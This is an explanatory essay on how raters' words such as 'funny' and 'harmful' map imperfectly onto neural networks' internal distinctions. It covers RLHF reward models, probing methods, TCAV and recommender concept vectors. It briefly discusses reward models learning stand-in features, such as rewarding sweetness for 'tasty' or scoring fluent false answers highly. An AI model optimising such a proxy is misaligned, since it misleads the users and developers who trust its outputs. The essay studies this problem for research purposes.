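# The mismatch between raters' words and an AI model's internal distinctions

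## What raters say and what a network represents

People use ordinary words to tell AI systems what they want. A developer asks for "concise" answers, a paid reviewer marks a reply as "harmful", or a user clicks that one answer is "better" than another. The neural networks behind these systems work in numbers, and during training each network learns to sort its inputs by distinctions that no person chose. Some of those distinctions correspond closely to a human word. Others match only part of what the word means, or track something that usually occurs with it. The mismatch between raters' words and a model's internal distinctions covers both kinds of failure. It matters because developers train models on ratings, and a score that follows the wrong distinction trains the model toward the wrong behavior.

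A *rater* is anyone who scores or compares a model's outputs, whether as a paid worker or an ordinary user. A *criterion* is the word or phrase for the quality that raters judge. Its *intended meaning* is what the rater would apply it to after looking carefully. Raters in a hurry may judge differently, so a rating can depart from the intended meaning before any network trains on it.

### From a word to a trained model

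An instruction such as "be concise" in a prompt changes a model's output but not its internal settings. Developers use ratings to change those settings. A rater may label a single output ("harmful", or four out of five for helpfulness) or compare two outputs and choose one. Comparisons remain common because they are simple and fit standard models of choice, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Records of these choices are called *preference data*.

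Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the reason for collecting them: nobody can write down a precise formula for what people want from a model's outputs, so the choices serve as a proxy. The usual procedure, which shares its name with Lambert's book and goes by the initials RLHF, runs like this:

1. A language model that can already follow requests writes two answers to the same prompt.
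2. A rater reads both with the criterion in mind and picks one.
3. The developer trains a second model, the *reward model*, to give every answer a numerical score, so that picked answers score higher than rejected ones.
4. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

By step 4 the rater has gone home. The reward model's score is all that remains of the word.

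Step 3 usually rests on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to one prompt, then

P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives about 73%, and a three-point lead about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise −log of the probability it assigned to the rater's actual choice, which heavily penalises confident wrong predictions. The predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every answer to a prompt changes none of them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves this property and cautions that the formula does not imply that human values are literally a single number.

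The rater's word appears in neither the formula nor the training objective. If the guidelines ask for the more "harmless" answer this month and the "wittier" one next month, both stay the same, and the word can affect training only through which answer the rater picks. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) explains that because the objective models the choice but not the qualities that decided it, the reward model has to infer those qualities from patterns across many examples. If most of the winning answers in a dataset happen to be detailed or polite, the reward model may put more weight on detail and politeness everywhere, including in cases where neither affected the choice.

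The choices are imperfect evidence too. Raters work under instructions, time pressure and ambiguity, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out, and may reward a confident tone in a wrong answer. Preference data also often comes from language models acting as judges, according to *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026).

### Reading a distinction off a network

A network processes an input in layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, often thousands of them, called its *activation* for that input. An activation can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per number. A *direction* is a vector in that space, and researchers use how far an activation lies along it to measure how strongly some distinction is present. This method relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*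 (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) states as the view that concepts form linear subspaces of a model's representations. The hypothesis is a working assumption with a good deal of support, but some concepts may not fit it.

To look for a network's counterpart to a human word, a researcher collects inputs that people have sorted by that word, runs them through the network, and trains a *probe* on the activations. A probe is a simple classifier, usually a linear one, which multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results with a constant, and predicts "yes" if the total is high enough. Its weights define a direction. A simpler method averages the activations of the "yes" examples and subtracts the average of the "no" examples. The direction produced by either method is called a *concept vector*. Both methods start from a human word, whereas a sparse autoencoder, which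 rewrites a vector as a combination of a few learned features, does not.

Once researchers have a direction, they can also use it for *steering*, which means adding a multiple of its vector v to the activation h while the model runs. The activation becomes h + αv, where α sets the strength of the change. The model continues computing from the altered activation, and the researchers observe how the output changes.

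Here is an invented example of what a probe can miss. A network reads descriptions of dishes, and a rater has labelled 100 of the dishes, half as "tasty" and half as not. Of the 50 tasty dishes, 45 are sweet, as are 5 of the others. A researcher trains a probe for "tasty", but the resulting direction represents only sweetness. The researcher then tests the probe on another 100 dishes, where half are again tasty but sweetness and tastiness are independent.

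| | First 100 dishes | Second 100 dishes |
|---|---|---|
| Tasty and sweet | 45 | 25 |
| Tasty, not sweet | 5 | 25 |
| Sweet, not tasty | 5 | 25 |
| Neither | 45 | 25 |
| Dishes the probe gets right | 90 | 50 |

The probe is 90 per cent accurate on the first set of dishes but no better than chance on the second. The first result shows that something readable in the activations goes along with the label in that set, but not what it is. The failure on the second set does not prove that the network lacks a distinction for taste, since it may have one that this probe did not need. To find out, the researcher would have to train a new probe on dishes like the second hundred, where sweetness does not help predict the label.

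A reward model can have the same problem. Suppose we draw one tasty and one untasty dish at random from the first set, and the rater chooses the tasty one. A score that measures only sweetness ranks 81% of such pairs correctly, ties on 18% and gets 1% wrong. Nothing in the Bradley–Terry objective rules out such a score, and a recipe-writing model trained on it would learn to add sugar.

### What a probe's accuracy leaves open

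Even without a misleading correlation, a probe may succeed because of its own capacity to learn. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a check for this. They trained probes to predict a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they built a *control task* by randomly assigning one of 45 tags to each word in the vocabulary, and trained the same kind of probe to predict those tags. The random tags have no linguistic content that ELMo could have learned, so a probe can succeed only by memorising which tag goes with each word.

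A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% of the real tags right and 92.8% of the random tags in the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores *selectivity*, which was 4.5 points for the larger probe and 26.0 for the linear one. The larger probe's result is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo, despite its slightly higher accuracy. Selectivity can also reverse a ranking based on accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0), which suggests that probes on the first layer were relying on the identity of the words. Wang and colleagues still use selectivity to measure how readable a concept is.

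Control tasks test the probe, but they don't show whether the network uses the information the probe finds. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this by making a distinction useless. They trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with any decision. A probe could still tell past from present in one such network's activations 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on an equal amount of ordinary data and 50% for guessing. Much of this accuracy came from the ready-made word vectors that the networks started with. When the experimenters started from random vectors instead, the figures dropped to about 63% and 64%, still above chance and nearly equal. In an artificial task with strings of letters, probes could even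 detect from the networks' activations a letter that the experimenters had scattered at random.

So a network's activations can encode a distinction that the network doesn't use. To test whether the network uses it, it is better to change the activations and see whether behaviour changes too. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this in *Amnesic Probing* with BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. They trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the directions it used, trained another on what was left, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common answer. Then they measured how well BERT still predicted words.

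Probes identified the start of a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, but deleting that information barely changed BERT's word-prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Probes identified fine-grained parts of speech about as well, at 89.5%, and deleting that information cut word prediction from 94.1% to 12.3%. The deletion removed 585 directions, and removing 585 random ones lowered accuracy to 56.5%, so only the further drop is due to losing part-of-speech information. Across the six properties in the study, a probe's accuracy had almost no correlation with how much the property mattered to BERT, though six is a small number for a correlation. Elazar and colleagues also acknowledge that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them by the layer they altered.

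Interventions can also mislead. Researchers often delete only the one direction that a probe found, but an unchanged output does not show that the network didn't need the information, because the same information may remain in other directions. Jiang (2026) shows this in *Refit the Probe*, using small models that track simple states, such as whether a string has so far contained an odd or even number of ones. In every case checked, a new probe trained after the deletion recovered full accuracy. In one pretrained model, deleting the single direction lowered task accuracy by 0.02%, while removing the whole readable subspace, as Elazar and colleagues had done, eliminated almost all of it.

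Conversely, steering tests whether *adding* a direction is enough to produce the behaviour. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat a consistent effect as evidence that the direction influences behaviour. They warn, however, that one push may disturb several features at once and that a direction found on one kind of data may fail on another. Steering also shows what a direction does, whatever its label. If pushing the invented recipe model along its "tasty" vector adds sugar to the recipes and changes nothing else, the label was wrong.

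### Four kinds of mismatch

A human word and a network's distinctions can fail to line up in at least four ways.

In a *split*, one word covers several distinctions. A diner may call soup "hot" because of its temperature or its chilli, and a cook asked to make it "less hot" needs to know which. In a *merger*, several words refer to one distinction. If a lamp's only control is a dimmer, requests for "softer", "cosier" and "dimmer" light all lead to the same turn of the knob. In a *stand-in*, a correlated distinction takes the place of the intended one. A shopper who judges the ripeness of strawberries by their redness does well until the shop stocks a variety that reddens before it ripens. In a *gap*, the word has no corresponding distinction, as when a guard has to find "the woman in the red coat" on a black-and-white monitor.

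Each kind of mismatch requires different evidence. To show a split, researchers can sort the examples by sub-meaning, fit a vector to each group, and check whether the vectors point in different directions and steer the model differently. If the vectors for two words nearly coincide and have the same effects when used for steering, that suggests a merger. Researchers can detect a stand-in only in cases where one quality is present without the other, like the second hundred dishes. Gaps are the hardest to establish, because a probe may miss a distinction the model does represent if the probe is too simple or has too few examples. Barez and colleagues list "not encoded, because the probe did badly" among the conclusions that probing cannot support.

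The two problems also need different remedies. More ratings of the same kind would not fix the sweetness problem, because they would repeat the correlation that caused it. The rater has to see sweet dishes that taste bad. With a split, extra examples help only if someone first notices that "hot" needs two labels.

### Earlier versions of the idea

People disagree about what to call things even when no network is involved. In the 1980s, users had to type the right word to make a computer find a file or carry out a command. Furnas and colleagues (1987), in *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, studied which words people choose unprompted for objects in five areas of application. They were surprised by how seldom two people chose the same term for the same object. In a passage that Durusau quotes on the weblog *Another Word For It*, they conclude that no single word, however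 well chosen, covers more than a small proportion of users' attempts, and that designers nearly always underestimate the problem. Their solution was to let the machine accept many aliases for each object, which raised success rates three- to fivefold.

Aliases work when the machine already has the right object and lacks only the name. Research on explainable planning, where a robot justifies its plan to a person, addresses a harder case. In *Explaining in the Presence of Vocabulary Mismatch*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2022) observe that a robot that learned its model of the world from data may represent it in ways most users could not decipher. They build explanations from concepts the user supplies and check whether those concepts are sufficient.

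In 2022 Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, drew the concepts that humans have and those that machines have as two overlapping regions, H and M. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim reprint the picture in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) and use it to argue for coining new words. Their example from the machine-only part is the 37th move of the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised expert players and may have rested on a pattern that no human had a concept for. In later work on chess, researchers extracted some machine-only concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters.

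For ratings, the main concern is the overlap between human and model concepts. A gap belongs in the human-only region, but splits, mergers and stand-ins can all look like shared concepts from outside. Hewitt and colleagues think that concepts that seem shared would prove different on careful inspection, but they offer this as a premise and do not measure it.

They also answer the objection that the problem will go away by itself because the overlap has grown quickly as models have grown. They reply that machines with superhuman abilities will add concepts that people lack, which will reduce the overlap again. Even if the objection were right, it would do little to resolve the narrower problem of raters' words. A network that represents both taste and sweetness still has to infer from the ratings which one the rater meant, and the ratings of the first hundred dishes barely distinguish the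 two. A better network might infer the meaning from what else it has learned about how people use the word, but the ratings alone would not force it to.

### When the learner misreads the person's concepts

*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) examines what goes wrong when a machine misreads the concepts of the person it is learning from. For example, someone might be standing in a bike lane. An observer who assumes that this person knows what a bike lane is might conclude that they want a bicycle to hit them, when the sensible conclusion is that they have not noticed the lane. People's behaviour depends on the concepts they use to understand a scene as well as on what they want, so an observer who gets those concepts wrong will also misjudge what they want.

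The setting is *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a program watches someone act and infers the rewards that would make the actions sensible. The standard method computes P(R | ζ), the probability of a reward function R given the observed path ζ, and assumes that the person planned the path with a correct picture of how the world works. Rane and colleagues infer two things together, P(R, T̃ | ζ), where T̃ is the person's own, possibly simplified, picture of what leads to what. They also give a bound on the damage from skipping T̃. The loss in performance can reach

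γ · |R|max / (1 − γ)² × (the largest difference between the true and the assumed workings of the world),

where |R|max is the largest reward and γ, between 0 and 1, says how much future rewards count. At γ = 0.9 the factor γ / (1 − γ)² is 90, and at 0.99 it is 9,900. These are ceilings. They say how bad a misreading could get and nothing about how bad it typically is.

In one example, Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food place. The bakery is in a courtyard she can reach only through a building that she doesn't know is unlocked, so she goes to the fast-food place, and a naive observer concludes that she prefers fast food. The simulation models this situation with grid mazes in which blue blocks are obstacles, but some blocks contain a "notch", a light blue square that a walker can pass through. A simulated walker who prefers the pink goal but overlooks notches reaches it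 in one maze out of three and settles for the yellow goal in the other two. The standard method confidently inferred that this walker preferred yellow, while the joint method correctly inferred a preference for pink. The two methods did about equally well when the walker understood notches.

Preference data can lead to the same mistake. A rater who overlooks a false statement in a fluent answer and picks that answer as "better" is in Alice's position. A reward model trained to treat that choice as correct will score the false statement too highly, even though the rater may have meant the right thing by "better".

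People seem able to allow for what a walker overlooks, which the standard method does not do. Rane and colleagues showed 100 participants replays of the same paths and asked whether each walker knew about notches and which goal the walker preferred. In three of the four scenarios, 98% or 99% named the right goal. In the hard one, where the walker overlooked notches and preferred pink, 70% did. The participants' answers correlated at 0.970 with the joint method's and at 0.757 with the standard method's, but each correlation rests on only four points. The instructions also told participants that walkers might not be paying attention to notches and that a goal could seem out of reach for that reason, so participants were given the hypothesis that the standard method lacks. The mazes contain only one feature that a walker could overlook, and the researchers knew about it and coded it in by hand.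 They acknowledge that real settings have countless such features and that a simple hard-coded model would not be enough there.

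## "Funny": finding a viewer's word inside a film recommender

A film recommender usually learns from star ratings alone. It is given no labels for which films are funny or violent, although viewers use those words to ask for films. In 2022 a team of researchers, most of them at Google, searched such a recommender for counterparts to its viewers' words, then checked whether different viewers meant different things by the same word. They used a form of concept vector that an earlier group had devised for image classifiers.

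### From "striped" to a direction

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) tested whether a human concept affects the decisions of an already trained network that was not taught to recognise that concept. Their running example is whether "striped" matters when a photo classifier labels an image "zebra". Their method is called TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors.

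1. Someone collects photos of striped things, plus a set of random photos as counter-examples.
2. The network processes both sets, and the researcher records its activations at one layer.
3. A linear probe trained on the two groups of activations gives the concept vector, which points towards the striped examples.
4. For each photo in a set of zebras, the researcher calculates how the network's "zebra" score would change if the activation moved slightly along that vector.
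5. The researcher repeats the procedure with other random photos to see whether the result holds.

The quantity in step 4 is the sensitivity of the score to the concept:

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the layer's activation for photo x, h turns that activation into the "zebra" score, and v is the concept vector, scaled to length 1. The gradient ∇h lists how fast the score rises with each number in the activation. Suppose the activation had only two numbers, and the score rose by 2 per unit of the first and fell by 1 per unit of the second. If v were (0.6, 0.8), then S = 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4, so moving the activation slightly towards "striped" would raise the score.

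The TCAV score is the share of zebra photos for which S is positive. It ignores the size of S, so a score of 1 can come from very small effects if they are all positive.

Step 5 is needed because any two sets of photos produce a vector, even two random sets. Kim and colleagues typically repeated the training 500 times, using different random photos each time, and kept a concept only if its scores differed consistently from 0.5, the value expected if the concept makes no difference. In one layer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, some vectors for "dotted" had high scores for zebras. They failed the test, and "striped" scored highest among the vectors that passed.

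A stable vector can still have the wrong name. To check a vector's name, Kim and colleagues sorted photos by how closely they matched the vector. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a vector for "CEO", pinstripes ranked highest, so the vector was at least partly measuring clothing, perhaps because the photos of CEOs showed suits and ties.

They also tested TCAV on a case with a known answer. They trained four networks on photos of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with printed captions, some of them wrong, then removed the captions to measure how much each network had relied on the picture. The TCAV scores for cabs and cucumbers closely matched these measurements. Fifty people shown heat maps of the important pixels instead correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, about the same as guessing.

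The method can also show where a network differs from an expert. One network graded diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. Its grade 1 predictions were sensitive to a kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade, and the network did often grade mild cases too high. The consulting doctor wanted the network to give that sign less weight.

Concept vectors have outlasted those image networks. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) lists methods derived from them for video and for explaining single images, and notes that such vectors are also used to steer language models towards traits like honesty.

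### One vector for "funny"

In *Discovering Personalized Semantics for Soft Attributes in Recommender Systems*, Göpfert, Haig and colleagues (2022) study *soft attributes*, qualities such as "funny", "violent" or "thought-provoking" that have no official list and that people may disagree on. Their recommender learns a vector for every film and every viewer from past ratings. It predicts a viewer's rating of a film by multiplying their two vectors number by number and adding up the results. The recommender isn't trained on viewers' tags, so any direction for "funny" among the film vectors must have formed because it helped to predict who likes what.

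The data came from MovieLens, a film-rating site where 138,000 users had given 20 million ratings and 465,000 tags to 27,000 films. Users had applied more than 28,000 of the 30,745 different tags to fewer than ten films each, too few to study, so the researchers kept 164 common tags.

The researchers had to infer the counter-examples, because nobody tags a film "not funny". If a user had tagged some films "funny", the researchers counted the films that user had tagged only with other words as not funny. This is reasonable but noisy, since a user may find a film funny and not bother to add that tag.

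They fitted the vectors in two main ways. One pools all users and trains an ordinary yes-or-no classifier. The other compares films only within one user's tags, and trains the vector so that a film the user called "funny" scores above one they did not. The loss for this second method has the same form as the Bradley–Terry objective for reward models, and it allows users to have different thresholds. Two people may agree that one film is more violent than another, while only one of them would call either film "violent". The pooled classifier treats their tags as contradictory.

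The pairwise vectors ordered 80.3% of held-out pairs correctly on average. The pooled classifier got 72.7% of labels right. These are different measures, so the gap between them does not cleanly show how much thresholds differ.

Göpfert and colleagues then looked at 13 tags that they expected to vary in subjectivity. With pairwise vectors, "sci-fi" scored highest at 90.5% and "funny" lowest at 77.5%. The narrower "dark comedy" reached 82.2%. So something in the recommender correlated with "funny", but a single direction fitted that word less well than the other tags.

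A straight direction also limits which tastes the model can represent. If "violent" is a direction among the film vectors, and predicted ratings rise or fall steadily along it, the model can represent a viewer who wants as much violence as possible or as little as possible, but not one who wants a moderate amount. To avoid this, the researchers also fitted vectors inside a neural network that computes the film vectors, where the relation to ratings can curve. Average accuracy rose only to 82.0%. Accuracy for "dystopia" improved from 85.0% to 88.2%, but for "funny" it fell slightly, to 75.4%. This may mean that people who care about funniness mostly want a lot of it or none.

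As a control, Göpfert and colleagues invented a tag for whether a film came out in an odd-numbered year. That should make no difference to anyone's enjoyment, and the pairwise vector for it ordered 50.5% of pairs correctly, about the same as guessing. No gap in the study is more convincing, because we would expect a recommender to lack a distinction that doesn't help it predict what people like. They also propose that if no vector is found for a tag, the tag is of little use for expressing preferences. That is less certain because, as they point out, a single vector may also fail when people use the tag in several ways.

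### One word, several senses

One viewer may call slapstick "funny" while another uses the word only for dry political satire. To find such differences, Göpfert and colleagues sort users into groups, fit a vector to each group, and move each user to the group whose vector best orders that user's tags. They repeat the last two steps until the groups stop changing, which took at most five rounds. They start with one group and add more as long as accuracy improves noticeably.

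They first tested this on simulated users, for whom the right answer was known. One invented tag had three unrelated senses, and each user used only one of them. A single vector ordered 61.5% of pairs correctly, while separate vectors ordered 92.2% correctly. For tags with only one sense, both methods were 99.2% accurate.

Real tags aren't labeled by sense, so the researchers merged tags to make words whose senses they knew. To make an artificial "funny", they relabeled one user's "parody" tags, another's "satire" tags and a third's "dark humor" tags as "funny". They made three more such words and compared them with genres, which should each have one sense, and with the odd-year tag. The figures show the share of pairs ordered correctly using pairwise vectors on MovieLens.

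| Tag | One vector | Separate vectors for groups of users | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd year | 50.5% | 59.3% | 8.8 |
| Comedy | 62.0% | 67.6% | 5.6 |
| Horror | 79.0% | 83.3% | 4.3 |
| Fantasy | 77.8% | 82.4% | 4.6 |
| Romance | 73.0% | 74.9% | 1.9 |
| "Monsters" (zombies, ghosts, vampires) | 71.8% | 89.2% | 17.4 |
| "Funny" (parody, satire, dark humor) | 70.5% | 87.4% | 16.9 |
| "Intrigue" (corruption, conspiracy, politics) | 66.0% | 83.4% | 17.4 |
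| "Relationship" (family, friendship, love story) | 63.4% | 84.0% | 20.6 |

The odd-year tag has no senses to discover, yet splitting its users still gained almost nine points. Göpfert and colleagues acknowledge that splitting often improves accuracy by overfitting, so a gain of nine points is not evidence of a second meaning. The merged words gained about twice as much, so the method can evidently separate senses that somebody has mixed together. But the researchers chose parody, satire and dark humor themselves, so the result doesn't show that viewers' own use of "funny" splits into those three.

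Evidence closer to ordinary use comes from a data set by Balog and colleagues (2021), in which 100 raters compared films they had seen. For each of 60 words, a rater saw one film as a reference point and marked up to ten others as having more of the quality, less of it or about the same. MovieLens users had often used 36 of the words as tags. Göpfert and colleagues measured agreement between vectors and raters as

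G = (A − D) / (A + D),

where A counts the pairs on which the two agree and D those on which they disagree. Pairs that the rater had placed on opposite sides of the reference film count double. G runs from −1 to 1, and (1 + G) / 2 is the weighted share of pairs on which they agree.

| Vectors from | One vector per word | Several vectors per word |
|---|---|---|
| MovieLens tags (36 words) | G = 0.199 (60% agreement) | G = 0.388 (69%) |
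| Raters' own comparisons (60 words) | G = 0.523 (76%) | G = 0.667 (83%) |

The low figure of 60% comes from the same kind of vector that ordered about 80% of pairs correctly when tested on other MovieLens tags. A vector can therefore predict how a site's users apply a word and still match other people's deliberate judgements only slightly better than chance. On this measure the pooled classifier, at 0.226, did a little better than the pairwise method, so different thresholds seem to matter less here than the first comparison implied.

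The benefit of having several vectors is harder to interpret. For the vectors from MovieLens, the researchers assigned each rater the sense that best explained that rater's comparisons, and apparently scored the vectors on the same comparisons. Choosing the best of several vectors raises agreement even if none of them captures a real sense. The number of senses also depended on the method. The pooled classifier found only one sense for 21 of the 36 words, while the pairwise method found only one for 4. Vectors from the raters' own comparisons averaged more than four senses per word. These counts show that people differ, but not how many meanings a word has.

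When a viewer asks for something "more funny", a recommender could add a multiple of the "funny" vector to the vector that represents the viewer, then pick new films to match. In simulations, recommendations improved over successive requests. But in the version based on MovieLens, the simulated viewers used each word to mean exactly what the recommender's vector measured, so the test excluded the mismatch. Göpfert and colleagues concede that this gave their system an advantage and call for trials with real users.

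### When the words run out

A recommender can ignore a word for which it has no vector, but a system that has to justify its decisions in a person's own words needs a way to detect when those words are not enough. The robot planners of Sreedharan and colleagues have this problem. An earlier paper, *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020), gives a working procedure. In that paper, a program plays video games and answers questions such as "why didn't you just walk left?"

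The user supplies a vocabulary of concepts, such as "on a ladder" or "skull on the left", with examples and counter-examples of each. A classifier learns to recognise each concept in the program's internal record of the game. When the user suggests an action that would fail, the program lists every concept that is false at that moment, including negated ones such as "no skull on the left". It then samples similar situations and crosses off any listed concept that is false in a situation where the action succeeds, because the action evidently does not need it. The program gives one of the remaining concepts as the missing condition, for example that moving left failed because there was a skull on the left. If none remain, it reports that the vocabulary is incomplete.

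Because classifiers make mistakes, the full version lowers a concept's probability step by step and drops the concept only when that probability falls below 1%. In tests on the games *Montezuma's Revenge* and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, it found the right concept every time, though in one case with a probability of only 0.51. The Sokoban concepts came from students who had played the game and described what seemed relevant. In a separate trial, 23 students who received these explanations whenever they made an illegal move solved a puzzle in 44 seconds on average. Another 25, who saw heat maps of the screen instead, took 134 seconds. Heat maps are a weak comparison because they show where to look without stating the rule.

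The alarm catches some missing words, but not when another word happens to fit the same samples. Suppose that pushing a box requires a switch to be on, and the user has a word for "lamp lit" but none for the switch. If the lamp was lit in every sampled situation where pushing worked and dark in every one where it failed, the program would wrongly identify the lit lamp as the requirement. The list would not be empty, so the alarm would not sound. Only a situation with the switch on and the lamp dark could expose the error.

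A stricter idea is to build the words into the network. Sreedharan and colleagues cite Koh and colleagues (2020) as an example of work that forces decisions to go through concepts a user has specified. In such a network, called a *concept bottleneck model*, the first part scores the input on each named concept, and the second part receives only those scores. A film recommender of this kind might reduce every film to three scores, for "funny", "violent" and "romantic", and predict ratings from them. That seems to rule out hidden distinctions, and anyone could correct a wrong score by hand.

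The weak point is that a score can hold more information than its label describes. Say the recommender gives funny films a score near 0.9 and others a score near 0.1. If training also rewards accurate ratings, it could give short funny films 0.91 and long ones 0.89. A reader sees "funny" both times, but the second part of the network can recover the film's length from the difference. This is called *leakage*. Rounding every score to yes or no would prevent this form of it. A drop in accuracy after rounding would be a warning that the extra decimals had mattered, though they might only have recorded how funny a film is. Rounding does not help if the network sometimes marks a film "violent" when it isn't, because doing so helps it predict ratings. Penalising wrong labels during training discourages this but does not rule it out.

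A bottleneck can also attach a name to the wrong evidence. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding by Raman and colleagues (2023) that some of these models use parts of the image far from an object to judge whether the object has a property. In such a model, the part of the bottleneck labeled with the property's name would be detecting a stand-in for it.

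### How much depends on the counter-examples

Every concept vector is a contrast between a set of examples and a set of counter-examples, and people usually choose the counter-examples with less care. Wenkmann and Garreau worked out how much the vector varies when the counter-examples are picked at random. With N counter-examples, the variance falls roughly as 1/N, so using ten times as many cuts it to about a tenth. They confirmed this on images, text and tables, and on models that combine images with text.

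The TCAV score does not stabilize in the same way. An analyst may get 0.7 on one run and 0.5 on the next, and conclude first that a concept matters and then that it does not. The score depends only on whether each sensitivity is positive, and some sensitivities are so close to zero that a tiny change in the vector flips their sign. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend averaging the score over several runs, and using as many counter-examples as possible when the vector itself matters, as in steering.

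Adding more examples does not help if they are the wrong kind. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, and fitted vectors for the features that dermatologists look for. With random skin images as counter-examples, the vectors classified only 50–65% of images correctly. With images that experts had marked as lacking the feature, they classified 60–75% correctly. Vectors for irrelevant things such as a ruler in the photo reached 80–90%, so the ruler was easier to detect from the network's activations than the medical features were. The meaning of each medical vector also depended on which counter-examples the researchers used to fit it.

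The same issue affects current work on language models. In *POOLBENCH*, Agarwal (2026) fitted vectors for 17 concepts in three models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. Probes detected "academic tone" and "bureaucratic" almost perfectly, but did little better than chance on "hedging" and "causation". Agarwal made the counter-examples for the two hard concepts by rewriting the same passages without the telltale words, whereas those for the easy concepts came from different sources. To limit the problem, Agarwal used at least three kinds of source for each concept, but some of the high scores may still reflect the passages' topics or origins.

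### Words that travel together

Even well-chosen counter-examples cannot separate two qualities that nearly always occur together. Nicolson and colleagues showed this by training three networks, each on a different set of computer-generated images of coloured shapes. Colour and shape were independent in the first set, only triangles could be red in the second, and every triangle was red and nothing else was in the third. The vectors for "red" and "triangle" were unrelated in the first network, slightly similar in the second and almost identical in the third.

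In the third result, the network seems to have merged the two concepts, which its training gave it no reason to separate. The second result is more troubling for anyone using the method. That network's task included spotting striped triangles of any colour, and it recognised all 2,374 of them in the test images. Yet by TCAV's measure, "red" mattered to that decision. Nicolson and colleagues attribute this to the overlap between the vectors. The network's perfect record makes heavy reliance on colour unlikely, but it does not quite prove them correct, because the network might have relied on redness a little and still got every image right. The researchers also found that a vector for "red" points away from "blue" and "green", so it partly means "not blue".

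As one remedy, Kim and colleagues suggested contrasting related concepts directly, for instance striped textures with dotted and meshed ones. More recent work, such as *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025), separates correlated vectors after fitting them.

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (December 2025) tested how much correlation between properties probes can tolerate in two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They generated about 382,000 sentences with known values for four properties: active or passive voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They then varied how strongly pairs of values were correlated, for example by making more of the science sentences positive. Probes identified the right properties about equally well at correlations up to 0.5 and less well above that. They still outperformed sparse autoencoders, which learn features without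 labels, up to about 0.9. Researchers who know which word they are looking for therefore do better to collect labelled examples of it than to rely on a sparse autoencoder.

Finding a property was easier than changing it alone. The autoencoders' features mostly tracked a single property each, but when Mueller and colleagues steered with the best feature for one value, such as "positive", values of the other properties changed too. They define *selectivity* as the change in the intended value divided by the summed changes in all values of the other properties. The averages ranged from 0.25 to 0.84. At 0.25, the unintended changes add up to four times the intended one. Since there are seven to nine unintended values, each changes about half as much as the intended value on average. Making the training sentences less correlated did not remove the problem.

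The features also did not interfere with one another. Steering with two at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so each feature had side effects of its own. This part of the study did not steer with vectors fitted to labelled examples, and it measured the changes with a probe on the models' last layer rather than in finished text. Both models are also small. Mueller and colleagues add that four properties in artificial sentences cannot show how often steering fails in practice.

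Agarwal's benchmark partly fills that gap by testing vectors built from labelled real text and judging them by what the models wrote. Vectors that detected a concept well often did little to make a model produce it, and for most concepts, steering changed how often the concept appeared by less than five percentage points. The method used to compute a vector, such as subtracting one average from another, affected detection far more than the choice of which words' activations to combine.

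A recommender's "funny" vector can score well and still produce poor recommendations when a viewer asks for "something funnier". Adding the vector may make the recommended films lighter, shorter or more American as well as funnier. To find out, someone would have to vary one quality at a time and ask the viewer who made the request whether the results match what they meant.

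## "Harmful": a judgement of danger and a habit of refusing

If viewers disagree about "funny", some get a poor recommendation. Disagreement about "harmful" matters more, because developers use that word to train chat models on which requests to answer and which to refuse. Early on, developers did little to define it. Bai and colleagues, who trained an assistant at Anthropic in 2022, left "harmful" and "harmless" largely to their raters' judgement. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) points out that two widely used sets of safety labels, BeaverTails and WildGuardMix, also lack detailed guidelines.

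### What raters call harmful

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) measured how much judgements of danger vary. They had 123 raters in the United States judge each of 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Most rating tasks use three to five people per conversation. A companion set has 990 conversations and 173 raters from India and the United States. According to *SimBench* (2025), the companion set's raters judged whether the chatbot's last reply seemed "unsafe overall" for any reason.

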